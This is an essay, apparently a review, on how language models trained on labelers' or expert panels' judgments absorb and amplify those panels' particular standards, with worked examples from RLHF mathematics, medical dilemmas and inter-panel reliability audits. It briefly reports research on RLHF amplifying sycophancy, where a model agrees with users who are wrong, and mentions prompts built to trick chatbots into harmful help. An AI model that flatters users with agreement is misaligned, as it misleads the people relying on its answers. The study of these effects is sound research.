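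BERT could often identify writers without the code. When the team trained it to do so, its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer.

Geva and colleagues checked whether the models depended on these habits by testing them on questions from people whose work had been left out of training. They repeated this with five groups of five occasional writers from each collection. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. On the other two collections, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

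To check whether the unfamiliar writers had simply asked harder questions, the team took the most productive writers and moved 10 to 30 percent of each one's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which wouldn't happen if the questions were merely difficult, but it hardly changed on MNLI. MNLI had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, compared with 84 writers and about 5,500 examples for OpenBookQA, and no writer dominated it to the same extent.

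This is better evidence than the intensive care study that a model can fit its own labelers and fail with others, at least when a few people write most of a small collection, as expert panels often do. But BERT had learned far less before this training than current models have, so it was more likely to rely on shortcuts, and the effect may differ in size for current models.

### Words that chatbots overuse

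Current chatbots have measurable habits, such as frequent use of the word "delve", and some researchers trace these habits to the people who judged the models' answers. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared versions of a small Llama model from Meta before and after training on human preferences. Both versions completed the same 9,853 half-finished medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the earlier version to 51.4 in the later one, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and it used 813 of those more often than the abstracts' human authors had.

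The two versions differ in other ways, including training to follow instructions, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts. In each pair, the abstracts covered the same subject at nearly the same length, but one had many of the favored words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is widely used, so that the participants would resemble the workers AI companies often hire. After careless participants were removed, the rest chose the abstract with more of the words in 52.4 percent of 4,039 comparisons.

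That preference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The main analysis treats all 4,039 choices as independent, though each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Juzek and Ward report its result as highly significant, but the test they cite compares the preference with zero rather than with 50 percent, which would mean no preference. The same figures give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49.3 to 55.5 percent, which includes 50 percent. Participants also tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. In those pairs, they chose the version with more favored words only 46.6 percent of the time.

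If the preference is real, it could come from the labelers' age or dialect, or from the task itself, since someone skimming two unfamiliar abstracts may take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward leave the cause open. It matters to developers because hiring different labelers would fix a problem of dialect but not one of skimming.

Raw training text is another possible source. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that chatbots may have learned their habit of denying one claim in order to assert another from advertising copy and motivational posts, but that human feedback is the more likely cause. It also reports that earlier work by Juzek and Ward found no evidence that model design, the method of choosing words or the raw text explained chatbots' overuse of certain words.

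In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied one form of the habit, the phrase "rather than", in research papers on language technology. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 2026 papers, it used the phrase 2.24 times per 1,000 words, about twice as often as the originals. They also found that raters in public preference datasets tended to favor answers containing the phrase, as did publicly available reward models.

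Two of the researchers also judged 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing where each came from. They found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that comparing single answers can't reveal this irritation, which comes from seeing the same device repeatedly. A contrast may make one answer sound precise, and a labeler who sees only that answer has no reason to mark it down. An expert panel could likewise approve sensible advice to see a doctor in each reply without noticing that it becomes tiresome to someone who has read it forty times.

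Yet training on preferences doesn't always produce such habits. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the published training stages of Tülu 3 and found that the model used "rather than" no more often after preference training than before. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) finds a similar inconsistency in em dashes, counting 10.6 per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.1 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from Meta's Llama models. An early version of one Llama model used 0.49 per 1,000 words and the fully trained version used none, so training can evidently remove a habit as well as strengthen one. The paper attributes these differences to human feedback, but companies keep most of their training methods private, so other steps could explain them.

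### How a mild preference can grow

Training pushes a model toward whatever scores higher, even slightly, so it can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The same mathematics applies to any feature of an answer.

Reinforcement learning rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the starting model, and its ideal solution gives each answer the probability

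new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(β × score).

β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores, so a weaker penalty for drift means a larger β. Suppose answers differ only in whether they tell the user to see a doctor, and a share p of labelers' choices favors the answers that do. A reward model fitted to those choices will separate the two kinds of answer by log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this into the formula gives

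new odds of the advice = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^β.

If the starting model gives the advice in 5 percent of its answers, training has the following effect:

| Choices favoring the advice | Share of answers with it, β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 52.4% | 5.5% | 12% | 48% |
| 60% | 7% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 11% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

With a β of 30, a preference as slight as the one in Juzek and Ward's experiment would raise the share of answers containing the advice from one in twenty to almost half. With a β of 10, a 60 percent preference would raise it to three quarters, even though labelers rejected the advice in 40 percent of their choices. The calculation is correct, because the choices record how often labelers preferred the advice, while training uses them to determine what the model writes.

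Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a feature's effect depends on what else raises the score. Shapira and colleagues show that under light training, a feature becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average. Under heavy training, a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can matter more than the average and can reverse the direction of the change. If the starting model never gives the advice, or always does, there is no variation for training to work on. In their experiments, score gaps favoring agreement were common, and the models' behavior drifted in every setup they tried.

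The problem can also arise with a simpler method than reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model write several answers and shows the user the one that scores highest. If the model gives the advice 5 percent of the time, and the advice adds even a tiny amount to otherwise equal scores, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will contain it 56 percent of the time.

Other kinds of model can exaggerate patterns in their training data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work showing that image classifiers can link gender with particular activities more strongly than their training photographs do, and a later study in which the effect varied with the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions may push many labelers' choices in the same direction,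 in which case pooling the choices won't cancel the shift. They propose ways to test this.

### When labelers disagree for reasons the model can't see

A mild majority preference is the simple case, but labelers may also fall into groups that want different things. A reward model normally receives their choices without any record of who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context and prove what the reward model learns without it.

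Assume that labelers compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model is free to give each answer any score. Let r_a be the score of answer a, and let p(a, c) be the share of choices that favor a over c. The reward model predicts that share as σ(r_a − r_c), where σ stands for the usual formula that turns a gap in scores into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until, for every answer a,

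sum of σ(r_a − r_c) = sum of p(a, c),

with both sums running over all the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it really had. Now suppose that a won more often than b but received a lower score. The model would then predict fewer wins for a than for b, and the two sides could not both balance. So answers with higher average win rates always get higher scores.

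Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. A developer who pools experts' choices is in effect using this rule, usually without having chosen it.

Such an election can pick a winner that suits nobody. Suppose two equally large groups of psychiatrists compare four chatbot replies to a user in distress. One group wants the reply that refers the user immediately, and the other wants the reply that keeps the user talking. The third reply does a little of each, and the fourth is a platitude. The first two columns of numbers show how much each group values each reply, out of 10.

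| Reply | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average value | Average win rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Conversation | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| A little of each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Platitude | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | −0.53 |

The half-and-half reply gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the platitude, even though both groups consider it poor and its average value is lower than that of either group's favorite. The reward model would also predict that 63 percent of psychiatrists prefer it to the referral, when 50 percent actually do. If a specialist model began by giving the four replies equally often, training with a β of 10 would make it give the half-and-half reply about 99 percent of the time.

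The result also depends on which replies are compared. Without the platitude, the other three would tie. Labelers could exploit this. If group 1 pretended to prefer the platitude to the half-and-half reply, the latter would lose its lead and all four replies would have the same win rate.

A compromise might be right if both groups valued it at 9, but their choices would look identical, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many it has. For example, an extra warning helps on average if half of all patients gain 3 points from it and half lose 1, but it does harm on average if half gain 1 and half lose 3. In both cases, half of the choices favor the warning.

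Hidden context does less damage when it acts like random error. The reward model still ranks answers by their average value, as intended, if labelers' reactions vary around that average in the same way for every answer and independently of one another. Occasional slips of attention might meet these conditions, but consistent differences in what psychiatrists want do not.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, it learns an average μ and a spread s for every answer, and predicts that

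probability of preferring A to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A large spread warns that labelers may have judged the answer by different standards. Developers can then examine those answers themselves, or score each answer near the bottom of its range, so that training avoids answers that some labelers would strongly reject.

The team tested this on a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic, in which raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies in one half and the less harmful in the other. A reward model could have inferred from the question which standard applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models without data on which standard lay behind each choice. The replies themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for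 harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method had detected the hidden disagreement.

The team also tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25 percent of the prompts. A version that learned a range of scores for each reply, and rated each reply by the bottom 1 percent of its range, did so for 13 percent. This version was 66 percent accurate on ordinary helpfulness questions, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

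This is encouraging for cases where the safest answer is also the best one. It would not help in the psychiatrists' case. A cautious score would again pick the half-and-half reply, because both groups value it at 3, while each of the better replies is worth 0 to one of them. A developer can see from a range of scores that the panel is divided, but someone still has to decide how the model should respond.

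### Training the same model on two panels

The most direct way to measure how much of a panel's judgment a language model learns would be to have two independent panels from the same pool of experts write targets for the same questions, then train copies of one model on each panel's targets. The developer would train several copies per panel, because training runs can differ by chance, and then ask all the copies new questions that both panels had also judged.

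Suppose the panels gave different verdicts on 20 percent of the new questions, and copies of the model trained on the same panel differed on 5 percent. If copies trained on different panels differed on 20 percent, they would have learned roughly as much disagreement as the panels had. If they differed on 40 percent, training would have exaggerated the disagreement. If they differed on only 6 percent, training would have passed on little of it, perhaps because the starting model's habits were stronger than what a few experts had taught it. The intensive care study has part of this design, but it used single consultants, small classifiers and one training set from each consultant. The studies of overused words compared models that differed in many ways besides their labelers.

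## Whose judgment ought to set the target

Even if a model copied a panel's judgments exactly, without the exaggeration that training can add, the developer would still need a reason to give users that panel's answers rather than someone else's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the reason depends on the labelers' role, which developers seldom state. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence, as a witness does. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it mistaken.

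### What the labelers are there to do

Each role needs a different panel. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to a company that wants people to judge a medical chatbot's replies. Evidence appears twice because it can concern either a medical fact or what people want.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the company's judgment | Physicians who answer as its staff would | "Which reply best fits company policy?" | Compare them with staff's own answers | Majority vote, which staff may overrule |
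| Evidence about a medical fact | Physicians who know the subject best | "Is this dose safe, given what you know?" | See whether physicians agree | Majority vote |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample of patients, or people who know their views well | "Would most patients find this reply cold?" | Don't use agreement or staff's answers | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the chatbot ever say this?" | Don't use agreement or staff's answers | A rule that people can accept as fair |

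When physicians extend the company's judgment, the company can overrule any answer it dislikes, because the aim is to reproduce its own view. When they give evidence about a drug dose, the company has no good reason to ignore them unless it knows something they don't. Agreement is a sensible check on factual evidence, although later outcomes are a better one. It is the wrong check on preferences, because patients who want different things should disagree, and removing the outliers would delete some of the preferences the company set out to measure.

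Coyne thinks labelers can gain authority if they represent the wider population and the developer has agreed to let them decide. Nine physicians from a hiring platform don't represent patients, and may not represent physicians either. They are qualified to give evidence about medicine, but they have no authority of this kind over what patients should want.

Projects often mix the roles. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Yet the researchers also asked labeler applicants which groups they could judge, a question that makes most sense if the labelers know something the researchers don't. Vague instructions also mix the roles. If a company asks only for "helpful" replies, one physician may apply company policy, another may follow personal conviction, and a third may guess what patients would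 like. Some mixtures make sense. A company that aims for medical accuracy should choose labelers for their medical skill, even though they are working toward the company's goal.

Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer credits independent people with a standard it largely controlled, so that they seem to be to blame for bad replies. For example, it would be wrong to hold the clinicians who helped with ChatGPT's mental health replies responsible for the whole result, because OpenAI's staff wrote the guides to desired behavior.

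### The argument for an expert panel

Developers who rely on specialists seldom spell out why the specialists' judgment should be the target. Their argument seems to be that specialists judge better than other people, that their expertise covers the question, and that agreement among the members of this panel is evidence of the right answer.

Specialists plainly judge better in much of diagnosis, but this is less obvious when the judgment involves weighing one harm against another. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two scans for bowel cancer. The enhanced scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened but raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false alarms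 to find when people would prefer the standard scan. The median professional would accept 1,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, and the median patient would accept 4,250, the largest number offered.

The researchers had told patients that about one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At the patients' figure, finding one more cancer would cause eight or nine perforations, compared with two or three at the professionals' figure. A specialist could fairly say that some patients hadn't understood the numbers. Twenty-seven patients preferred the enhanced scan however many false alarms it raised, and this group had less formal education than the others. About a third of the participants who at first refused to trade agreed to after seeing slides that stressed the harms. But the patients were also of screening age, while all but one of the professionals were under 55. Better information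 can correct a misunderstanding, but it can't show that someone who understands the risks and still dreads a missed cancer more has made a medical error.

Expertise may cover only part of a question. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a healthy 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90 percent of boys his age. His growth hormone level is below the usual American cutoff but above the one that many other countries use. An endocrinologist can estimate how much height he might gain from two years of daily injections, but the boy, his parents, his doctor and his insurer may all disagree about whether two extra centimeters would be worth the injections. Yu and colleagues therefore separate an outcome's probability from its value to each person, as the threshold model does. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports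 that GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to answer as the endocrinologist and argued against it when told to answer as the insurer.

Physicians can reply that weighing such things is part of their training and daily work. They have seen what treatments do to people, which most patients have not. That experience is valuable, but it doesn't lead physicians to the same answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.244. If medical expertise settled these questions, the physicians should have agreed far more often.

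Agreement among panel members is weaker evidence that they are right when they share a trainer or a textbook, because they can also share its errors. On factual questions, a developer can reply that agreement is still some evidence, and stronger evidence when the members judged independently. On questions of values, agreement shows mainly what the members prefer. Even so, if clinicians of many kinds all recoil from a treatment they have given, that may be a reason for others to hesitate. Such unanimity is hard to find where values conflict. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a young woman with anorexia and heart complications who refuses a feeding tube. When clinicians were asked whether to insert it anyway, 53 percent prioritized preventing imminent harm and 47 percent prioritized her autonomy.

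Even if a panel's judgments are correct, it doesn't follow that the panel should decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A defender of panels can answer that a chatbot only gives advice, which users may ignore, and that some standard has to be the default. This is a good answer if users can easily find other advice, but asking the same model again seldom provides it. Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to 12 models ten times. On 82 percent of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times, and recommendations varied no more on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. Random recommendations would be no better for patients, who would learn more from being told that doctors disagree.

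Chandak and colleagues also estimated from these choices how much weight each model and physician gave to four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. As a group, the physicians gave the patient's wishes 44 percent of the weight. Eight models had priorities within the range that covered nearly all the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes only 6 to 13 percent. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. Newer models may also differ from those tested.

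The estimates also depend on labels showing which principles each option promotes or violates. When eight physicians redid those labels, they agreed with one another 59 percent of the time. With the new labels, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles, although largely the same models remained closest to the physicians and furthest from them. Measuring a model's values therefore also requires a panel to label the options.

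### One reply about chest pain

Suppose someone has had a dull ache in the chest since last night, feels otherwise well, and asks a chatbot whether to go to an emergency department. A physician who labels the reply "go now" as good or bad answers several questions at once.

The medical question is how likely this person is to be having a heart attack or a similar emergency. According to *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019), as few as 10 percent of people who come to American emergency departments with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. *Prehospital risk stratification in patients with chest pain* followed 1,208 patients taken to hospital by ambulance, and 10.2 percent died or had a heart attack within three days. Neither figure covers people who only ask a chatbot, and their risk may be lower. Weinstock and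 colleagues add that a patient's account, an examination and an electrocardiogram can't settle the diagnosis even together, and a chatbot usually has only the account. Specialists can still give the best available estimate, and later outcomes can test it. Suppose they put the risk at 3 percent.

At that risk, sending 100 such people to hospital would catch three emergencies and cause 97 unnecessary visits, or about 32 for each emergency. Whether that is too many depends on how one weighs false alarms against missed cases. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* reports a survey of about 300 general practitioners, most of whom would accept up to 50 unnecessary referrals per true case. A physician with that limit would send this person to hospital, but one with a limit of 20 would not.

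Studies can show how many referrals a particular rule would add and how many missed events it would prevent, but not what ratio between the two is acceptable. In the same research, one version of a scoring rule would have added 29 referrals and missed three fewer major cardiac events, or about ten added referrals for each extra event caught. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, says that science will not supply the acceptable ratio and calls for a discussion that includes people outside medicine. Physicians also use different limits. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites a survey in which emergency physicians would tolerate missing fewer than 1 percent of major cardiac events, and an analysis that found 2 percent acceptable because further tests also do harm.

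Even an agreed limit needs careful wording. A rubric that allows "a 2 percent miss rate" could mean that a rule may miss 2 percent of emergencies, or that 2 percent of the people it sends home may have one. Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain, 100 of them have an emergency, and the rule sends 600 home. It could miss two emergencies under the first reading and twelve under the second.

The last decision is whether to go, and the person at risk should make it. Someone whose father died young of a heart attack may want to be examined at a risk of 0.5 percent. Someone caring alone for a small child, or facing a large bill, may prefer to phone a doctor first at 3 percent. A chatbot can state the risk, make a recommendation and ask what might keep the person from going. It shouldn't delay care in a possible emergency with a long interview about values, so it needs a default for people who can't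 or don't want to weigh the risks themselves.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate fact from value this cleanly. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes their argument, deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Asking physicians for a probability instead of a verdict answers much of this objection, because they can say "3 percent" without deciding whether 3 percent is enough to act on. Some value judgments remain, because someone has to decide which events are bad enough to include before anyone can measure the risk. The ambulance study counted only deaths and heart attacks as major events, while the international trial also counted unstable angina and unplanned procedures to restore blood flow.

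Coyne recommends splitting labelers' work into separate dimensions, each with a suitable panel. For chest pain, specialists could write the criterion on stating the risk, patients and the public could help set the threshold for recommending a visit, and a third criterion could require the reply to leave the choice with the user. This costs more than hiring one panel. Coyne accepts that developers must also ask who should decide how many points each criterion carries.

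### Claims that don't rest on expertise

Physicians have a claim to set the standard because they are accountable as well as knowledgeable. They hold licenses, owe duties to their patients, and can be disciplined or sued over bad advice. Chandak and colleagues argue that society trusts clinicians with value judgments because professional ethics binds them, and that algorithms have no equivalent basis for trust. But a physician who labels replies for a developer doesn't normally become the user's doctor, so much of this accountability doesn't apply to the labels. It applies most when the panel uses a published guideline that other doctors and patients can challenge.

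Liability can also distort a doctor's advice. The Dutch survey mentions the legal pressure that doctors feel when they assess chest pain. A doctor who refers a patient partly to avoid being sued is weighing their own risk as well as the patient's, and a model trained on such referrals would pass that caution on to its users. Doctors who use the model may then find it hard to go against its advice. Yu and colleagues note that legal scholars are still working out who is liable when a physician overrides an AI recommendation, as one might when the patient wants something else.

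Patients have the strongest claim over choices that mainly affect their own lives, and so do clients in other professions. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to abide by the client's decision on whether to settle a case, and financial advisers routinely ask how much risk a client will accept. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* warns that AI that ignores patients' values could bring back paternalism. Asking patients what they want isn't enough if the answer barely affects the advice. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two medical cases and gave them to four models. The models' responses acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment.

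That was a small pilot, with one run per condition, and the models scored their own recommendations. A small shift can also be right when the medical facts strongly favor one treatment. But the pilot shows why a rubric that gives points for mentioning the patient's preferences could reward a polite mention even if those preferences didn't change the advice. *Data over dialogue* (2025) warns of a different risk, that clinicians may trust a system's inference about a patient's values over the patient's own account.

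Surveys of patients can help set a default, but not decide for an individual. Yu and colleagues point out that a person's values may differ from the group's, that the wording of a question can change the answer, and that every voting method has limitations. Some patients have no settled preference. Patients also can't decide alone when their choices can harm others, as when antibiotic use leads to resistant bacteria or unnecessary visits fill an emergency department.

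Those shared costs are the best reason to involve the wider public. A representative group could hear from physicians about the consequences of different referral thresholds and then choose one. Its members would not need to diagnose anyone, which answers the objection that the public lacks medical knowledge. They could still overlook a minority with unusual needs, and a threshold that suits a city with a nearby hospital may not suit a remote village. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who worked on the growth hormone paper and the study of physicians' priorities, leads a project to compare models with the decisions of different communities. Harvard Magazine mentions rural India and cities in China and the United States as possible settings.

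Developers also have some right to set the target. Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product speaks, so its judgment is a reasonable standard for tone and style. Open extension also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame a panel for its choices. The case for developers' judgment weakens as the stakes rise, because a few people at a company would be making serious choices for users who never gave them that power.

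A developer could even adopt one expert's judgment, provided it said so. In the experiment that Harvard Magazine describes, Kohane acted as a "one-person expert panel" and decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should have priority. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a prompt instructing the model to consider how much each patient would benefit from being seen a day earlier. That instruction contains a value judgment, since another doctor might favor the sicker patient or the one who had waited longer. When Kohane supplied sample decisions as a guide, GPT-4 moved closer to his choices and Claude moved further away. A developer that announces a standard therefore still has to check whether the model follows it.

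*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to publish such checks. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would judge a large set of cases in which values conflict, and a label would show whose choices each AI system most resembles. For example, if a man has back pain, a system built for a hospital that earns money from each scan might recommend one, while an insurer's system might recommend waiting. Both answers could be medically defensible, and the label would help a doctor see the difference. A model may need more than one label, because GPT-5.2 gave more aggressive advice in Basu's heart case than in the cancer case. Labels also help most when people can act on them. A hospital can compare systems before it buys one, but its patients usually have to accept the system it chose.

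## Tests that reveal a panel-specific standard

A developer who decides that specialists should set a target still has to find out whether the targets reflect the specialty or only the panel that wrote them. Agreement within the panel can't answer this. Suppose several panels score the same replies, and the variation in their scores has three sources: differences between replies that any panel in the specialty would see (S), differences that only the members of one panel see because of something they share (P), and individual differences (E). Then

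agreement within a panel = (S + P) / (S + P + E)

agreement between panels = S / (S + P + E).

If S is 0.40, P is 0.30 and E is 0.30, members of the same panel agree at 0.70 and members of different panels at 0.40. A developer with one panel sees only the 0.70, which would be the same if S were 0.70 and P were zero. A confidence interval doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the usual methods assume that the raters stay the same.

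The tests below run from strongest to weakest at exposing P. Outcomes would come first if more questions had them.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second panel writes its own targets | A standard peculiar to one panel | Errors the whole specialty shares |
| Later outcomes or published guidelines | Errors that every panel makes | Questions with no outcome or guideline |
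| Outside experts score the finished model | Whether the panel's standard reached the model | Flaws that outside experts also overlook |
| One panel scores every item, some of them twice | Leniency, case-specific judgment and inconsistency | Anything the panel's members share |
| The same experts repeat their ratings | Inconsistency | Every stable difference |

### A second panel that starts from scratch

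The second panel needs a different trainer and should not see the first panel's targets. It also has to write its own targets, because experts readily approve criteria they would never have thought of. Labels are easy to compare, but two rubrics will differ in wording even when they require the same things. The developer can instead score one set of model answers with both rubrics and check whether the same answers score highest.

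Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, adapt Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between two groups:

cross-kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e.

As in Krippendorff's alpha, D_o is the disagreement about the same item and D_e the disagreement between items picked at random, but each comparison here takes one judgment from each group. Dividing by the agreement within the groups shows how similar their standards are:

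normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa in group 1 × kappa in group 2).

A value near 1 means that people agree with the other group about as much as with their own. In the opening example, the value would be 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57.

Wong and colleagues tried this on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Paid members of the public in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had labeled the same videos on the same platform.

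| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

People within Mexico City agreed fairly well about which faces showed contentment, as did people within Kuala Lumpur, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. Either city's internal agreement would have seemed acceptable on its own. Awe also had a low cross-kappa, which measures agreement between the cities, but mostly because people in the same city hardly agreed about it either.

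Local culture may explain these results. An audit can rule out that explanation by drawing its second panel from the same place as the first, as the RAND replication did.

### An audit with 100 replies and two panels of three

Suppose a developer draws 100 chatbot replies at random from the training data. Each member of the original panel of three and a new panel of three marks every reply acceptable or not. The 600 judgments would take 50 hours at five minutes each and cost $7,500 at $150 an hour. The table shows an invented result, with the number of replies in each cell.

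| Approvals in panel A | 3 in panel B | 2 in panel B | 1 in panel B | 0 in panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 26 |

Each panel is unanimous on 80 replies, and half of its verdicts are "acceptable", so neither panel is more lenient. Members of the same panel agree 87 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.73 (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84). Members of different panels agree 69 percent of the time, a cross-kappa of 0.39 (0.24 to 0.53). The gap between kappa and cross-kappa is 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49), and the normalized cross-kappa is 0.53.

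A model trains on a panel's combined verdict, and *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that this verdict is what should be checked for reliability. Here the two panels' majority verdicts give opposite targets for 28 replies (19 to 37), and both panels are unanimous on 16 of those.

The intervals account for chance in which replies were sampled, but not in which experts were chosen. Six experts can form two panels of three in ten ways. If it made no difference who sat on which panel, the real division would still produce the largest gap about one time in ten, and judging more replies can't strengthen the evidence beyond that. Eight experts judging 75 replies each would also make 600 judgments, but they can form two panels of four in 35 ways, so the real division would produce the largest gap by chance only one time in 35. A developer with a fixed budget should usually hire more experts and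 have each judge fewer replies.

The developer should decide what counts as a warning before seeing the results. One reasonable rule would require a kappa of at least 0.60 within each panel and a gap of at least 0.15, with an interval that excludes zero. The gap would also have to be the largest among all possible divisions. These cutoffs are a matter of judgment, and a medical project might want stricter ones.

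| Kappa within panels | Cross-kappa | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.68 | The panels largely share a standard |
| 0.73 | 0.39 | Warning: much of the agreement belongs to each panel |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | The experts share little, in or out of a panel |

If panels discuss each reply before recording a verdict, the developer should compare the panels' final verdicts and keep each member's answer from before the discussion to see what the discussion changed.

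### Outcomes, guidelines and outside graders

An audit can show that two panels differ but not which is right. Outcomes can sometimes show which is right, but only with many cases. Suppose the replies concern chest pain and 3 percent of the people asking have an emergency. The 28 disputed replies would then include about one emergency, which is too few to judge the panels by. Finding 30 emergencies among the disputed cases would require about 1,000 of them, or about 3,600 cases in all. A developer would need archived records with known outcomes and would have to hide those outcomes from the panels.

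Comparing the targets with published guidelines is a cheaper test. A panel that contradicts a guideline without giving a reason deserves a closer look, but guidelines come from panels too and seldom specify details such as how many reminders a reply should contain. Agreement also means little if the experts consulted the guideline while writing the targets.

Outside experts can instead score the finished model by their own criteria. A low score alone could mean the model is poor, so they should also score the version from before the specialist training, without knowing which is which. Suppose the original panel finds 50 percent of replies acceptable before training and 85 percent after, while outside experts go from 50 to 60 percent. The panel sees a gain of 35 points and the outsiders a gain of 10, so 25 points of the improvement appear only when the panel's standard is used. This test costs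 less than training one model on each panel's targets, but the developer can run it only after paying for the specialist training.

### Crossed designs and repeated ratings

In a crossed design, every expert scores every reply. If the experts score the replies again some weeks later, without knowing that they are repeats, the developer can separate occasion noise, pattern noise and level noise. Occasion noise is half the average squared difference between an expert's two scores for the same reply. To find pattern noise, the developer averages each expert's two scores for a reply, then subtracts the expert's general leniency and the reply's general quality. The variance of what remains is pattern noise plus half the occasion noise. The spread of the experts' overall averages gives level noise.

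*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which applies the method to AI raters, gives the general formula for the reliability of an average. For k experts who each score the items m times, it becomes

reliability = item variance / (item variance + pattern noise / k + occasion noise / (k × m)).

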